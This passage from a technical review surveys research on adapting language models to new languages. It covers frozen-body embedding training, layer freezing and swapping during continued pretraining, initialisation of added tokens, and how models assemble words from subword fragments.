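The most direct test of reuse is to freeze the transformer body and train new embeddings, so that the model has to handle the new language with the mechanisms it already has. Such experiments show how much of the language those mechanisms can handle, but not how much a model relies on them when training can change all of its weights.

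### An English model with a new vocabulary

Multilingual BERT, a masked-word model that Google trained on Wikipedia in 102 languages, could often do a task in other languages after being fine-tuned on it in English. Artetxe, Ruder and Yogatama (2019) wanted to explain this surprising ability in *On the Cross-lingual Transferability of Monolingual Representations*. The usual explanation was that the languages shared word pieces, such as numbers and web addresses. Joint training gave each shared piece a single vector for all languages, which supposedly pulled the rest of the languages' vocabularies into a common space.

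Artetxe and colleagues built a model with no joint training and no shared word pieces, in four steps:

1. They pretrained a BERT model on English text only.
2. They froze its body, replaced the English embeddings with random vectors for a separate vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, and trained only these vectors on text in a second language.
3. They put the English embeddings back, held them fixed, and fine-tuned the body on an English task.
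4. They swapped in the embeddings from step 2 and tested the model on the same task in the second language.

The body learns only from English text, and the two sets of embeddings never appear in the same training run. Step 4 can therefore work only if the English-trained layers can use the vectors that step 2 produced for the new tokens.

The main test was XNLI, in which a model decides whether one sentence implies another, contradicts it or does neither. Guessing would score 33%. The basic method averaged 67.8% over 15 languages including English, compared with 71.1% for models that had the same separate vocabularies but were trained jointly on English and one other language. The method's average rose to 70.0% when the second language was given its own position embeddings, to allow for its word order, and random noise was added during step 3. With the position embeddings but not the noise,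 the method matched or beat multilingual BERT in the languages with published scores, for example by 69.7% to 63.8% in Chinese and 75.1% to 74.3% in Spanish. But multilingual BERT divides its capacity among 102 languages, so the models trained jointly on two languages are the fairer comparison.

Shared word pieces can't explain these results. The two vocabularies shared no vectors, even for identically spelled strings, except those for a few special symbols such as the one that marks a masked word. The jointly trained pairs also did slightly better with separate vocabularies (71.1%) than with a shared one (70.4%).

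Reuse was less complete on a harder task, finding the answer to a question in a paragraph. The basic method scored 61.1 out of 100 for overlap with the correct answer, compared with 65.0 for multilingual BERT and 67.0 for the jointly trained pairs. When Artetxe and colleagues also trained small adapter layers between the frozen ones, the score rose to 66.8. A little extra processing in the second language therefore closed nearly all of the gap left by training new embeddings alone.

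### Meaning and grammar

To find out what the frozen body contributed, Artetxe and colleagues reversed the direction of transfer. They trained models on ten other languages, gave each one English embeddings by the same method, and probed it in English. The converted models were about as good as an English-trained one at judging whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences.

The converted models did much worse at grammar. On a test of choosing the verb form that agrees with the subject, where guessing would get 50%, they scored between 57.6% and 73.6%, while the English-trained model scored 86.5%. Artetxe and colleagues took this as a sign that grammar is harder to transfer than meaning.

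One of their controls suggests a different explanation. They gave the English model new English embeddings, trained while its own body stayed frozen. It scored only 58.2%, lower than nearly all the models that had started from other languages. When a relative clause separated the subject from the verb, its accuracy fell from 91.6% to 49.9%, no better than guessing. Differences between languages can't explain this, because the body had already learned English grammar. The new embeddings had failed to engage a mechanism the body already had. A low score with a frozen body is therefore weak evidence that a language needs a new mechanism.

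In *Cross-lingual Transfer of Monolingual Models*, Gogoulou, Ekgren and colleagues (2021) also adapted models to English, but they trained all the parameters. They took BERT models for Swedish, Dutch, Finnish and Arabic, gave them an English vocabulary, and trained them on English Wikipedia for one pass. On GLUE, a collection of English tests, the resulting models averaged between 75.5 and 77.9, compared with 73.0 for a model that started from random weights and had the same English training. Similarity to English made little difference, as the better of two Arabic models scored higher than the Dutch one.

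On a probe for word meaning, the transferred models scored 59.5–61.1% and the model trained from scratch scored 56.7%. Scores on a probe for the grammatical structure of sentences differed little, and Gogoulou and colleagues concluded that the transfer helps with meaning but not with syntax. Yet the largest gain on GLUE was in CoLA, a test of judging whether sentences are grammatical, where the model trained from scratch scored 25.7 and the transferred models scored 33.3 to 43.7. The probe may not have detected grammatical knowledge that fine-tuning could use.

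The study shows that weights learned from one language are a good starting point for another, even a distant one. It doesn't show that the old mechanisms survived, because training could change all of them. The transferred models also received more training in total.

### Embedding-only training on a multilingual model

In *Embedding Structure Matters*, Downey, Blevins and colleagues (2023) found that the frozen-body method failed on XLM-R, a masked-word model trained on about 100 languages. They adapted XLM-R separately to eight languages, each time replacing its vocabulary with about 33,000 tokens made for that language. They trained either the embeddings alone or the whole model after an initial phase with its body frozen. They then fine-tuned each model to label words by part of speech, a task on which the unmodified XLM-R averaged 86.4%.

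| Starting values of the new embeddings | Only embeddings trained | All parameters trained |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 59.2% | 72.4% |
| Random, but within the region of the token's script | 67.6% | 86.9% |
| Copied if XLM-R already had the token, otherwise random | 75.9% | 80.9% |
| Copied if possible, otherwise matched by script and position in the word | 82.5% | 91.3% |
| Copied if possible, otherwise a weighted average of similar tokens (a method called FOCUS) | 84.8% | 91.7% |

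Downey and colleagues attribute the failure to the layout of XLM-R's embeddings. When they projected the vectors onto two dimensions, tokens in the Latin and Cyrillic scripts formed separate clusters, away from most other scripts. Each cluster also divided into tokens that begin a word and tokens that occur inside one. The frozen layers depend on a token's vector being in the right region for its script and position in the word, and vectors that start from a single random cloud don't move there during training. An English-only model has far less of this structure, which would explain why Artetxe and colleagues could start from random values.

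The table supports this explanation only in part. Starting in the right script region gained 8 points over a fully random start, while copying known tokens gained 17, so individual token vectors matter more than the region. Random values also did badly when the whole model was trained, so much of the failure comes from the starting values rather than the frozen body.

With the best starting values, freezing the body lowered the score by less than one point for six of the eight languages. In Russian, for instance, the score was 98.3% with a frozen body and 98.4% without. Nearly all the average loss came from North Sami and Erzya, a language of Russia that was absent from XLM-R's original data. The unmodified XLM-R had labelled these two languages worst. With a frozen body, Erzya fell from 76.1% to 48.6% and North Sami from 92.1% to 73.6%.

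The Erzya result could mean that the body lacks a mechanism and has to change, or that the embeddings had too little data to reach a mechanism the body already has. The language's unfamiliarity can't be the whole reason, because the body that Artetxe and colleagues trained only on English reached about 73% on XNLI in Greek. They trained the Greek embeddings on all of Greek Wikipedia, whereas Erzya has very little text. Labelling parts of speech also depends more on word endings than XNLI does.

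### Training the outer layers

More recent studies let only some layers change, to test which ones matter. They start from a common description of multilingual models, in which the early layers convert words into meanings shared between languages, the middle layers work with those meanings, and the late layers convert the result back into words. If this is right, a new language requires changes to the early and late layers but can use the middle ones as they are. Bandarkar, Hu and colleagues (2026) provide one kind of evidence for the description in *Multilinguality in Hybrid Attention LLMs*, where they compared the vectors for English sentences with those for translations into 13 languages. In ordinary transformers, the similarity rose smoothly towards the middle layers and fell again before the output. In newer hybrid models, which replace most attention layers with recurrent ones, it changed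 abruptly around the remaining full-attention layers, so the description may fit them less well.

In *Positional Cognitive Specialization*, Salim, Ku and Pao tested this by teaching Javanese and Sundanese to the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2. They froze the model and then unfroze its 32 layers two at a time, starting from the input in one series of runs and from the output in another. In a third series, they unfroze equal numbers of layers at both ends.

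The first and last layers had different roles. For translating single words from French, German, Russian or Chinese into Javanese, training the last ten layers gave high accuracy, while training the first ten gave no improvement. For translation out of Javanese, training the first layers helped, but training the last ones hardly did. Training only the last layers also gave poor results on sentiment analysis and on school questions about the language, which require understanding but little writing.

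Salim and colleagues trained only the four layers at each end of a 32-layer model, a method they call CogSym, and came within 2–3% of the results from training every layer. To check that position mattered, they moved the two groups of four inwards in steps. Word translation scores fell with each step, and when the trained layers met in the centre, the model did about as well as one with no further training.

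Unlike CPT, these runs were instruction tuning on a small dataset of 52,000 instructions, translated into each language with Google Translate. The dataset may have been too small for even full training to build anything in the middle layers, in which case freezing them would do little harm. The runs that trained both ends also updated the input and output embeddings, which aren't counted in the 25%.

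### Swapping half the model

Tran, Tran and colleagues (2026), in *Disentangling Continued Pre-Training*, studied actual CPT, across several language families, scripts, model sizes and architectures. They conclude that it adapts a model selectively. The ability to solve tasks stays in what they call a semantic hub, which CPT preserves, while the layers that connect the hub to the input and output adjust to the new distribution of tokens. (They also argue that attention does more of this adjusting than the feed-forward blocks.)

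Their strongest evidence comes from swapping layers between a base model and the same model after continued pretraining. Exchanging 50% of the parameters lowered performance by only 0.3%, so the changes to those weights contributed almost nothing to the scores.

The result is also evidence against a hidden rotation of the features, which would probably have made the old and new layers work poorly together. On the scale from reuse to novelty, the result best matches the old circuit with new inputs, at least for the tasks that Tran and colleagues measured.

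Many of the changes CPT makes may also be unnecessary in other settings. *Diffract*, a study of CPT on mathematics, code, instructions and ordinary text, found that up to 60% of the updates to attention heads could be undone without measurable loss.

### Freezing the last layers instead

A different study recommends freezing the second half of the network, including the last layers that CogSym trains. Wu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Freeze Deep, Train Shallow*, continued the pretraining of Qwen3-0.6B, a small model from Alibaba, on 262 billion tokens of Chinese. They compared three runs on C-Eval and CMMLU, two sets of Chinese exam questions with four options each:

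| Layers trained | C-Eval | CMMLU |
|---|---|---|
| All | 26.6% | 25.1% |
| First half | 29.4% | 28.3% |
| Second half | 25.4% | 25.2% |

Wu and colleagues chose this division after examining Qwen3 models with short prompts about opposites, such as "hot" and "cold". In the later layers, the logit lens showed the largest relative changes in the probability of the final answer. In the earlier layers, the effect of erasing the examples in the prompt varied most from layer to layer. They inferred that the later layers carry out the task and should stay fixed. But the logit lens mainly detects an answer once the model has begun turning it into a word, so it could show the same pattern if earlier layers had already computed the answer.

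The exam scores are also too low to support strong conclusions, since guessing would score 25%. Wu and colleagues give no score for Qwen3 before the extra training, so the best run may simply have damaged the model least. When they prompted this model to complete a sentence about Beijing and Shanghai, it wrote that Shanghai had been the capital of China after 1949.

As far as the two studies can be compared, they may disagree because their tasks differed. Qwen3 could already write Chinese, and exam questions only require choosing an option, whereas Llama 2 had to learn to write Javanese. When Salim and colleagues tested understanding alone, they too found that the early layers mattered more than the late ones. Both results fit the idea that early layers have to change when the model must read unfamiliar text, and late layers when it must write it.

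An experiment with real CPT supports the second half of this rule. In *Specializing Without Forgetting*, Ahuja and Blevins (2026) trained Google's 34-layer Gemma 3 4B on 25 billion tokens in 32 languages. They then reset six layers at a time to their original weights and measured reading comprehension and translation. They scored translation with ChrF, which measures how closely the short character sequences in a translation match those in a reference translation, from 0 to 100.

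| Layers returned to base (numbered from 0) | Change in reading comprehension, percentage points | Change in translation, ChrF |
|---|---|---|
| 0–5 | +2.2 | +0.3 |
| 5–10 | +4.1 | +0.8 |
| 10–15 | +5.9 | −3.5 |
| 24–29 | −0.3 | −4.3 |
| 27–32 | +0.4 | −18.5 |
| 28–33 | +0.7 | −8.0 |

Undoing the changes to the layers near the output made translation much worse but barely affected comprehension. Freezing the last layers could therefore look safe on a multiple-choice exam even when the model needs to train them to write in the new language.

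Restoring the first nine layers gave more mixed results. It improved translation into English from Slavic, Germanic and Romance languages, but worsened it from Indic and Austronesian languages, which generally have less text online. New input processing may matter most for the languages that the base model knows least, as the Erzya result also suggested.

### Does ordinary CPT leave the middle alone?

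The freezing experiments show that a model can learn a language with a fixed middle. Their main weakness is that they don't show whether the middle stays the same when training can change it. The table shows that it changed in Gemma. CPT lowered reading comprehension from 69.9% to 60.2%, and restoring the middle 19 layers recovered 7.7 of the 9.7 points lost, so the changes to those layers did harm on this test.

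The changes to layers 10–15 also helped somewhat, since undoing them made translation worse. Part of that loss may come from a poor fit between old and new layers, though, and the last two rows of the table show how large such effects can be. The two groups in those rows share five of their six layers, yet restoring one caused more than twice the loss of restoring the other.

Freezing layers from the start avoids the problem of fit, because the other layers can adapt to them during training. Ahuja and Blevins did this in separate models for each of the five language families. They measured perplexity, which is e raised to the average loss, so lower is better:

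| | Perplexity in the trained languages | Reading comprehension |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | 10.19 | 69.9% |
| Ordinary CPT on one language family | 7.30 | 69.6% |
| The same with layers 10–15 frozen | 7.56 | 71.1% |

With those six layers frozen, the models still achieved about 90% of the improvement in perplexity, and their reading comprehension was slightly better than the base model's. Most of the language can therefore be learned without whatever ordinary CPT adds in layers 10–15. The remaining tenth of the improvement shows that changes in those layers help somewhat in predicting text, but not whether they amount to a new mechanism or a retuned one.

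Ordinary CPT on one family barely lowered comprehension, so damage to the middle isn't inevitable. The model that lost ten points had trained on all five families at once, with five times the data and a different training schedule, so the cause of the damage remains unclear.

Freezing the middle layers also seems to change what the outer layers learn. Ahuja and Blevins found that restoring layers 5–10 to their original weights after training improved translation in four of the five family models, while freezing the same layers during training improved it in only two. The two methods should have given similar results if freezing only prevented unnecessary changes. A model trained with a frozen middle is therefore an imperfect guide to the inside of a model like Swallow, whose developers trained all the weights.

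### What the tests can miss

The evidence for a preserved middle also depends on tests that give an advantage to a middle trained mostly on English. XNLI and the question-answering test of Artetxe and colleagues are translations from English, and the reading test used on Gemma has the same passages and questions in every language. Translated tests seldom require a distinction that English lacks, such as the levels of politeness that Javanese speakers express through word choice. Salim and colleagues did use questions written for Indonesian schools, but only those for primary school, because later years require cultural knowledge that their training data lacked.

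Two models can also predict text in a language about equally well but differ in how well they perform tasks in it. *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models under Continued Pretraining for Language Adaptation* (2025) compared continued pretraining with and without English text in the mixture. Adding English made little difference to perplexity in the target language but raised scores on tasks in that language, by more than 7 points for the 13-billion-parameter Llama 2 in Basque.

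A model with swapped layers may show the reverse, keeping its task scores but losing some of its grammar. The 0.3% loss that Tran and colleagues report doesn't rule this out. A stricter test would repeat their swap and measure perplexity and grammatical choices in the target language, including agreement between distant words, where the English model with fresh embeddings did no better than guessing.

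## What do newly added tokens connect to inside the model?

A new token's input vector determines which of the model's existing mechanisms the token can activate, and its output vector determines when the model outputs it. XLM-R's frozen layers worked well only with new embeddings that started out similar to the old ones.

### Why developers add tokens

Developers add tokens mainly to reduce fragmentation, the splitting of words into very small pieces. Fragmentation makes a model slower and more expensive to use, and less text fits into its context window. It can be measured by fertility, the average number of tokens per word, or by the ratio of tokens in a text to tokens in its English translation. *Defragmenting Language Models* (Mehta, Subramani and colleagues, 2026) reports this second measure for 111 languages, using the tokenizer of Alibaba's Qwen3-30B-A3B model. Odia, a language of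 eastern India, needs 9.79 times as many tokens as English, although the texts have about the same number of characters. The ratio is 9.02 for Burmese and 4.46 for Hindi, but only 1.43 for Vietnamese, which uses the Latin alphabet. A language's script predicts the ratio better than the amount of text available in the language does.

Each added token gets a new row in the input embedding matrix and another in the output embedding matrix. In common software, the tokenizer uses an added token wherever it matches the text, before applying the old vocabulary. This can split a word into more tokens than before. Mehta and colleagues give the example of "development", which a tokenizer might split into "deve", "lop" and "ment". If developers add the token "elop", the word becomes four tokens instead of three: "de", "v", "elop" and "ment".

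### Choosing the starting values

Let e₁ to e_V be the embeddings of the V tokens in the old vocabulary. Developers commonly start a new token's embedding in one of four ways:

| Method | Starting value of the new embedding |
|---|---|
| Random | Drawn from a normal distribution with the mean μ and standard deviation σ of the old embeddings: e_new ~ N(μ, σ²) |
| Mean of all tokens | e_new = (1/V) Σ eᵢ |
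| Mean of subwords | e_new = (1/n) Σ e(sⱼ), where s₁ to sₙ are the fragments the old tokenizer produces for the word |
| FOCUS | e_new = Σ wᵢ eᵢ, where the weights add up to 1 and are largest for old tokens that resemble the new one in a separate set of word vectors |

*Expanding the Lexicon of Ge'ez Based African Languages* (2026) starts every new Amharic and Tigrinya token from the mean of all existing token embeddings. Because the new tokens share one vector, they are indistinguishable as input and all get the same score as output until training separates them. Averaging only the embeddings of the old subwords that make up each new token gives most tokens different vectors. Li, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *TokAlign++*, instead copy the embedding of the most similar old token. They replaced a model's whole vocabulary this way and needed only about 1,000 training steps to restore its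 performance.

All of these methods except the random one build new vectors out of old ones. *Memory as a Markov Matrix* (2026) similarly describes training as a search for the combination of old embeddings that gives the right predictions for the new token. But being a combination of old embeddings is weak evidence of reuse. A vocabulary has over a hundred thousand vectors in a space of a few thousand dimensions, so almost any vector is some combination of them. Evidence of reuse has to come from what the layers do with the new vector.

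Averaging also makes vectors shorter. Suppose a word has n fragments whose embeddings have length 1 and are orthogonal (at right angles to each other). All the products between different fragments are then zero, which leaves

‖(e₁ + … + eₙ)/n‖² = (1/n²)(1 + … + 1) = n/n² = 1/n

The average therefore has length 1/√n, or 0.71 for two fragments and 0.58 for three. Real embeddings overlap somewhat, so they shrink less. To correct for this, developers can rescale the average to a typical length m:

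e_rescaled = m · e_new / ‖e_new‖

### What the starting values change

Joshi and colleagues compared more than 20 schemes for the Hindi tokens they added to NVIDIA's Nemotron-3-Nano-30B-A3B. They trained all parameters on equal parts Hindi data and data of the original kind, then measured the loss on Hindi text. They set m, used for rescaling, to the median length of the Hindi tokens already in the vocabulary.

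| Starting values | Loss before training | Loss after 50 steps |
|---|---|---|
| Mean of all tokens, with slight noise (the usual default) | 13.35 | 5.53 |
| Mean of the existing Hindi tokens, with slight noise | 10.88 | 4.74 |
| FOCUS, using only existing Hindi tokens | 7.55 | 3.28 |
| Mean of subwords | 7.50 | 2.81 |
| Mean of subwords, input vectors rescaled | 7.37 | 2.75 |
| Mean of subwords, input and output vectors rescaled | 17.62 | 2.91 |
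| As in the fifth row, but with longer fragments counting for more in the output vectors | 7.26 | 2.72 |

The default starts out with a higher loss than uniform guessing over the extended vocabulary's 156,672 tokens, which would give ln 156,672, or about 11.96. Rescaling helped on the input side but badly hurt performance on the output side. There, a vector's length multiplies its token's score, so rescaling exaggerated the scores of thousands of tokens at once.

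With the best scheme, the model took 50 steps to reach a loss that took about 321 steps with the default. On a Hindi knowledge test, it scored 57.0% after 500 steps with the best scheme, compared with 56.4% after 3,500 steps with the default.

The loss before training predicted these results poorly. When Joshi and colleagues copied only the longest fragment's embedding on the input side, the initial loss was 7.25, slightly lower than for the scheme that eventually performed best. After 50 steps it was 3.03, much higher than for the best scheme. They recommend choosing a scheme by a short training run instead.

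The choice also matters less as training goes on. The best scheme's lead over the default on the Hindi test fell from 25 points at step 500 to 6 at step 3,500. After about 50 billion tokens, the best extended model scored 63.8% and the unextended model 63.6%, but the extended model needed 36% fewer tokens for Hindi text. As with Swallow, the added tokens made the model more efficient but not noticeably more capable.

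### Borrowing the vector of an English word

A word's fragments may be unrelated to its meaning, so another approach starts from its English translation. In *Parameter-Efficient Vocabulary Expansion via Cross-Lingual Embedding Alignment*, Soegeng, Qorib and colleagues (2026) added about 380,000 words from ten languages to OLMo 3 7B, an open model. Their method, MATE, pairs each word with an English word and makes 87.5% of the numbers in the two embeddings permanently identical. They then continued the model's pretraining on sentences paired with their translations.

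On XQuAD, a question-answering test, the model got 45.0% of the answers exactly right. When the same added words started from random values, it scored 29.7%, slightly below the 30.7% of a model without any new tokens. A version that started from the English vectors but could change them freely scored 44.4%. The model can therefore learn to use a foreign word even when most of that word's embedding is the same as an English word's.

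Words with several meanings also remained usable with tied vectors. For example, the Chinese word 加油 can mean "refuel" or "cheer", but its embedding can be tied to only one English word. On a test of choosing the right sense of such words, MATE scored 53.7%, versus 45.5% for the model without new tokens. The layers can presumably infer the sense from context, as they already do for ambiguous English words.

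For translation out of English, however, random starting values did slightly better than English ones (38.0 against 36.7 out of 100). English vectors may help the model understand a word more than they help it decide when to write it. Also, the training data consisted of translations, which teach the same pairings that MATE builds in.

### Words that the model assembles for itself

Even without added tokens, a model has to recognise words that are split into several tokens. *From Tokens to Words* (Kaplan, Oren and colleagues, 2024) examined how models do this, mainly in the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2. It found that the early and middle layers merge the tokens into a representation of the whole word at the position of its last token, a process called detokenization.

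They first tested whether the model distinguishes real words from invented ones. They took 10,000 English words of two to four tokens and shuffled the tokens between words to make nonsense words, keeping typical beginnings and endings in place. They then used a simple classifier to separate the two groups based on the vector at the last token. It did little better than chance in the first layers but reached 89% accuracy at layer 13. At the second-to-last token, before the word was complete, it reached only 61%, so the model doesn't just recognise common sequences of tokens.

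Kaplan and colleagues next tested whether the merged vector identifies the word. They split words that have their own token, such as "cats", into artificial pieces, such as "ca" and "ts", and compared the vector at the last piece with every input embedding in the vocabulary. By layer 15, the closest embedding was that of the original word in more than 80% of cases.

Words without a token have no embedding to compare with, so the team tested them with a patching method called Patchscopes. They took the vector at each word's last fragment, inserted it as a single input embedding into a prompt asking the model to repeat a word, and checked whether the model wrote out the full word. It did so for 64% of words with vectors from layers 5 to 7, and for 77.4% with the vector from at least one layer. No layer's vector worked for the remaining 22.6%, which suggests that the model has no internal entry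 for those words.

#### How the merging works

The model seems to merge a word's fragments in two stages. In the first two or three layers, attention heads bring information from the earlier fragments to the last one. Attention between the fragments then falls by up to 90%. From about the third or fourth layer, feed-forward blocks add a vector that represents the whole word.

To test whether the second stage matters, Kaplan and colleagues split words such as "eating" into "eat" and "ing" and removed the feed-forward outputs that matched the whole word, in about 5% of the layers. The share of words they could recover from the last piece fell from 85% to 18%. Removing the same number of random outputs had almost no effect. They then asked the model for the capitals of countries whose names they had split in two. Accuracy fell from 88% to 74% when they removed random outputs, and to 41% when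 they removed those that matched the country's name. The model therefore relies on these outputs both to reconstruct a word and to retrieve facts about it.

### Turning an internal word into a new token

If the layers build a word's meaning, then averaging its fragments' embeddings leaves out most of it. Dobler, Elliott and de Melo (2025), in *Token Distillation*, make this argument with the word "palatable", which a tokenizer might split into "pal", "at" and "able". None of these says much about food. Their method keeps the model frozen and looks for a single input embedding e that has the same effect on the rest of the text as the fragments did:

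minimise over e: the average of ‖h_new(e) − h_old‖²

Here h_old is the model's last-layer vector at a later position in the text when it reads the fragments, and h_new(e) is the vector at the corresponding position when it reads the new token. At most 25 short examples per word are enough. Dobler and colleagues added biomedical words to eight models and tested them on medical questions:

| Input embeddings of the new tokens | Average score |
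|---|---|
| None added (original fragments) | 66.5% |
| Random | 57.5% |
| Mean of subwords | 60.8% |
| Trained to predict the next token | 63.0% |
| Trained with Token Distillation | 64.6% |

The distilled embeddings recovered about four fifths of the accuracy that random ones lost. Since nothing else in the models changed, a single input vector can replace most of the processing that the early layers would otherwise do on the fragments.

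Kaplan and colleagues take the internal word more directly. Their method, Tokens2Words, has three steps:

1. Find the earliest layer at which Patchscopes recovers the word, and save the vector r at its last fragment.
2. Convert r into an input embedding and an output embedding. For the input side, take every token i in the old vocabulary, with vector hᵢ at that layer and embedding eᵢ, and find the rotation or reflection T that minimises Σ ‖T hᵢ − eᵢ‖². The new embedding is then T r. A second map gives the output embedding.
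3. Adjust all the new embeddings with two further matrices, one for each side, trained briefly while the rest of the model stays frozen.

The map in the second step can't create a word's meaning, because it applies the same rotation to every word and the team fits it without using any of the new words.

On Arabic Wikipedia, the unmodified Llama 2 predicted 53.5% of tokens correctly. The figure was 53.2% with Tokens2Words and only 21.1% with the mean of subwords. Llama 2's original training data contained little Arabic, yet the model had internal representations of common Arabic words that could serve as tokens almost unchanged.

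### Fragments inside words, and languages with other scripts

Mehta and colleagues extended this work to 14 languages and found that models also recognise parts of words on the way to the whole. Their example is the name "Layla", which the tokenizer splits into "L", "ay" and "la". They tested it in four steps:

1. They ran the model on the name and saved the vector at each fragment in every layer.
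2. They inserted each vector in turn into a prompt that invites the model to repeat whatever stands in the placeholder's position.
3. With the vector at "ay" from the first layer, the model wrote "Lay", so it had already joined the first two fragments.
4. With the vector at "la" from the fifth layer, it wrote "Layla".

In many languages, prefixes emerged like this before the full word. Mehta and colleagues use these prefixes in FragMend, a method that adds both whole words and parts of words as tokens. It produces two to three times as many new tokens as Tokens2Words from the same small sample of text. A part such as "the" can occur in several words and have a different vector in each, so FragMend uses the vector from the occurrence where the part emerged in the earliest layer.

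To compare starting values for new embeddings, the team added the same words with each method and trained only those embeddings. Tokens2Words beat the other methods by about 20 points for several non-Latin-script languages. For Latin-script languages, starting each new embedding at the mean of the word's subword embeddings worked best. One likely reason is that Latin-script fragments are often meaningful parts of words, while an Odia word may be split into pieces of single characters.

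The new tokens still didn't match the old fragments on every task. The table gives scores for classifying a text's topic and for answering reading comprehension questions, where guessing would score 25%:

| Language | Topic: original model | Topic: Tokens2Words | Topic: FragMend | Reading: original model | Reading: Tokens2Words | Reading: FragMend |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gujarati | 82.8 | 84.5 | 83.9 | 79.6 | 75.0 | 68.9 |
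| Odia | 86.0 | 82.3 | 78.5 | 81.9 | 73.0 | 63.0 |
| Burmese | 81.9 | 82.6 | 79.6 | 76.0 | 72.8 | 61.6 |
| Amharic | 71.2 | 70.6 | 65.8 | 53.7 | 48.6 | 47.6 |

Topic scores held up fairly well, but Odia's reading comprehension score fell 19 points with FragMend. The new vectors seem to carry the general meaning of a text better than its details. More training, or training the layers too, might recover the missing detail.

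#### When the model barely knows the language

Tokens2Words did poorly for languages that Qwen3 doesn't officially support, such as Amharic. Mehta and colleagues suggest that the model's internal vectors for these languages are too weak to give good starting values. In languages with little text, at least a third of the candidate words failed the patching test, and words failed more often in smaller models.

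The method only adds words that the model can write out from their vectors. The added Amharic words passed this test, but their embeddings worked badly, so a missing internal word can't be the whole explanation. Repeating a word requires only its spelling, and a model may be able to assemble that without knowing what the word means. In languages like Amharic, an added token has an internal word form to connect to but perhaps little meaning behind it.

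### Reading new tokens is easier than writing them

Models often keep writing words in fragments even after developers have added tokens for those words. When Mehta and colleagues had their extended model translate into Hindi, its output used 12.4% fewer tokens than the old vocabulary would have needed. Using the new tokens wherever possible would have saved 37.6%.

*Vocabulary expansion through optimal initialization* (Linder, 2025) offers a possible explanation. Linder added tokens for code to a frozen DeepSeek model, trained their embeddings from random values, and measured which fragments they came to resemble. The output embeddings moved closest to the first fragment. For instance, when the model is about to write "numpy", its last layer produces a vector that favours "num", because the model has always begun the word with that fragment. The new token's output embedding has to match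 much the same vector, so the new token competes with "num".

The input embeddings moved closest to the last fragment under ordinary next-token prediction, but closest to the first when Linder trained them to reproduce the original model's predictions. All these cosine similarities were below 0.1, even though the loss had fallen substantially. Embeddings that started from the mean of their subwords kept a similarity of about 0.6 throughout training, and their loss also fell. A new embedding's similarity to its fragments is therefore better evidence of where it started than of which mechanisms it activates.

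### Teaching a frozen model an invented word

The new tokens discussed so far stand for words that already existed. *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary* (Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim, 2025) proposed inventing words for concepts that lack a convenient name and teaching them to a model without changing its weights. *Neologism Learning for Controllability and Self-Verbalization* (Hewitt, Tafjord and colleagues, 2025) tested the idea on Gemma 3 4B, a small chat model from Google.

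One study added a single token to a model and trained only that token's input embedding. Each of 700 questions was followed by a request that used the new token to ask for a certain kind of answer. The study supplied sample answers of that kind for each question, such as answers only one sentence long, and trained the embedding until the model produced similar ones. The model never wrote the new token, so the token needed no output embedding.

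Across seven properties, including flattery and wrong answers, the new words closed on average 92% of the gap between the model's usual behaviour and the sample answers. The lowest was 36%, for long answers. One request could also combine several new words.

The model could often explain its new words, although its training included no definitions. When Hewitt and colleagues replaced the new words in requests with the model's own descriptions of them, the descriptions closed 83% of the gap on average. Some explanations worked even though they made little sense to people. For example, the model gave "lack" as a synonym for the new word for single-sentence answers. Asking for "a lack answer" reduced its average answer from 42.9 sentences to 15.8, and had a similar effect on Gemini 2.5 Flash, a different Google model.

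The model could already flatter and give short answers, and training made the new embedding trigger these behaviors. Because the model can also describe the new word, the embedding must connect to more than the mechanism that controls the answer's length or tone. But it may not behave entirely like a normal word's embedding. Training sometimes made the embedding vectors unusually long, which could push the model into states that ordinary text never produces. Limiting their length tended to improve the results somewhat when training covered a wider range of requests.

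### When training can change the layers too

Token Distillation, Tokens2Words and neologism learning all leave the model's layers unchanged, and in each case a new token gains access to abilities the model already had. This is strong evidence for reuse, by the standard that the base model's own layers can do the task once they receive suitable vectors. Like the freezing experiments, though, these experiments show only that reuse is possible, and ordinary continued pretraining may connect the tokens differently.

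The Hindi runs by Joshi and colleagues show that a model can form useful connections for new tokens without informative starting values. The default values contain almost no information about individual words, yet within 3,500 steps the model that started with them was only 6 points behind the best one. Training may have connected its new embeddings to the words the model already assembled from fragments, or the layers may have learned to handle the new tokens in some other way. Losses and test scores can't distinguish between these possibilities.

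New mechanisms are most likely for words that the base model hasn't learned, such as the 22.6% that Kaplan and colleagues could never recover. Training has to supply the meaning of these words, and could store it in the new embeddings or in the feed-forward blocks. When a word is added as a single token, the early layers also no longer have to merge its fragments, so the heads and neurons that did this can take on other functions, unless the model still uses them for other words.

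Researchers could help settle whether new tokens use old mechanisms by putting the tokens' input embeddings after CPT into the base model, with its original layers. If the base model handled the new tokens correctly, the embeddings would be using mechanisms that existed before CPT. As with layer swaps, the researchers would first have to correct for any rotation, for instance with a map like the one in Tokens2Words.

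## Does the new language get neurons or parameters of its own?

Researchers have looked for particular neurons or weights that store what a model learns about a new language. Most of these studies score each neuron or weight by its importance to a language, then remove, freeze or train the highest-scoring ones. They cover dense models, which use all their weights for every token.

### A core that every language depends on

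Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2024), in *Unveiling Linguistic Regions in Large Language Models*, trained Llama 2 further on Arabic, Spanish, Russian, Chinese, Korean and Vietnamese, with 100,000 samples of text for each. They counted a weight θ as important if setting it to zero would change the loss L a lot. As in edge attribution, they estimated this effect from the gradient:

importance = |L(θ) − L(0)| ≈ |g · θ|

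Here g is the gradient, the rate at which the loss changes with the weight. A weight of 0.5 with a gradient of 0.02, for example, scores 0.01. They added up each weight's scores over all six languages, set the top 3% in each weight matrix to zero, and measured perplexity. The table gives results for the 7-billion-parameter model:

| Language | Intact model | Top 3% removed | Bottom 3% removed | Random 3% removed |
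|---|---|---|---|---|
| Russian | 12.1 | 170,777 | 12.1 | 13.7 |
| Japanese | 10.9 | 322,031 | 10.9 | 12.5 |
| Spanish | 17.1 | 51,941 | 17.1 | 19.0 |

Removing only the top 1% also disabled the model in all 30 languages that Zhang and colleagues tested, most of which were not used in the scoring. They call this 1% the core linguistic region.

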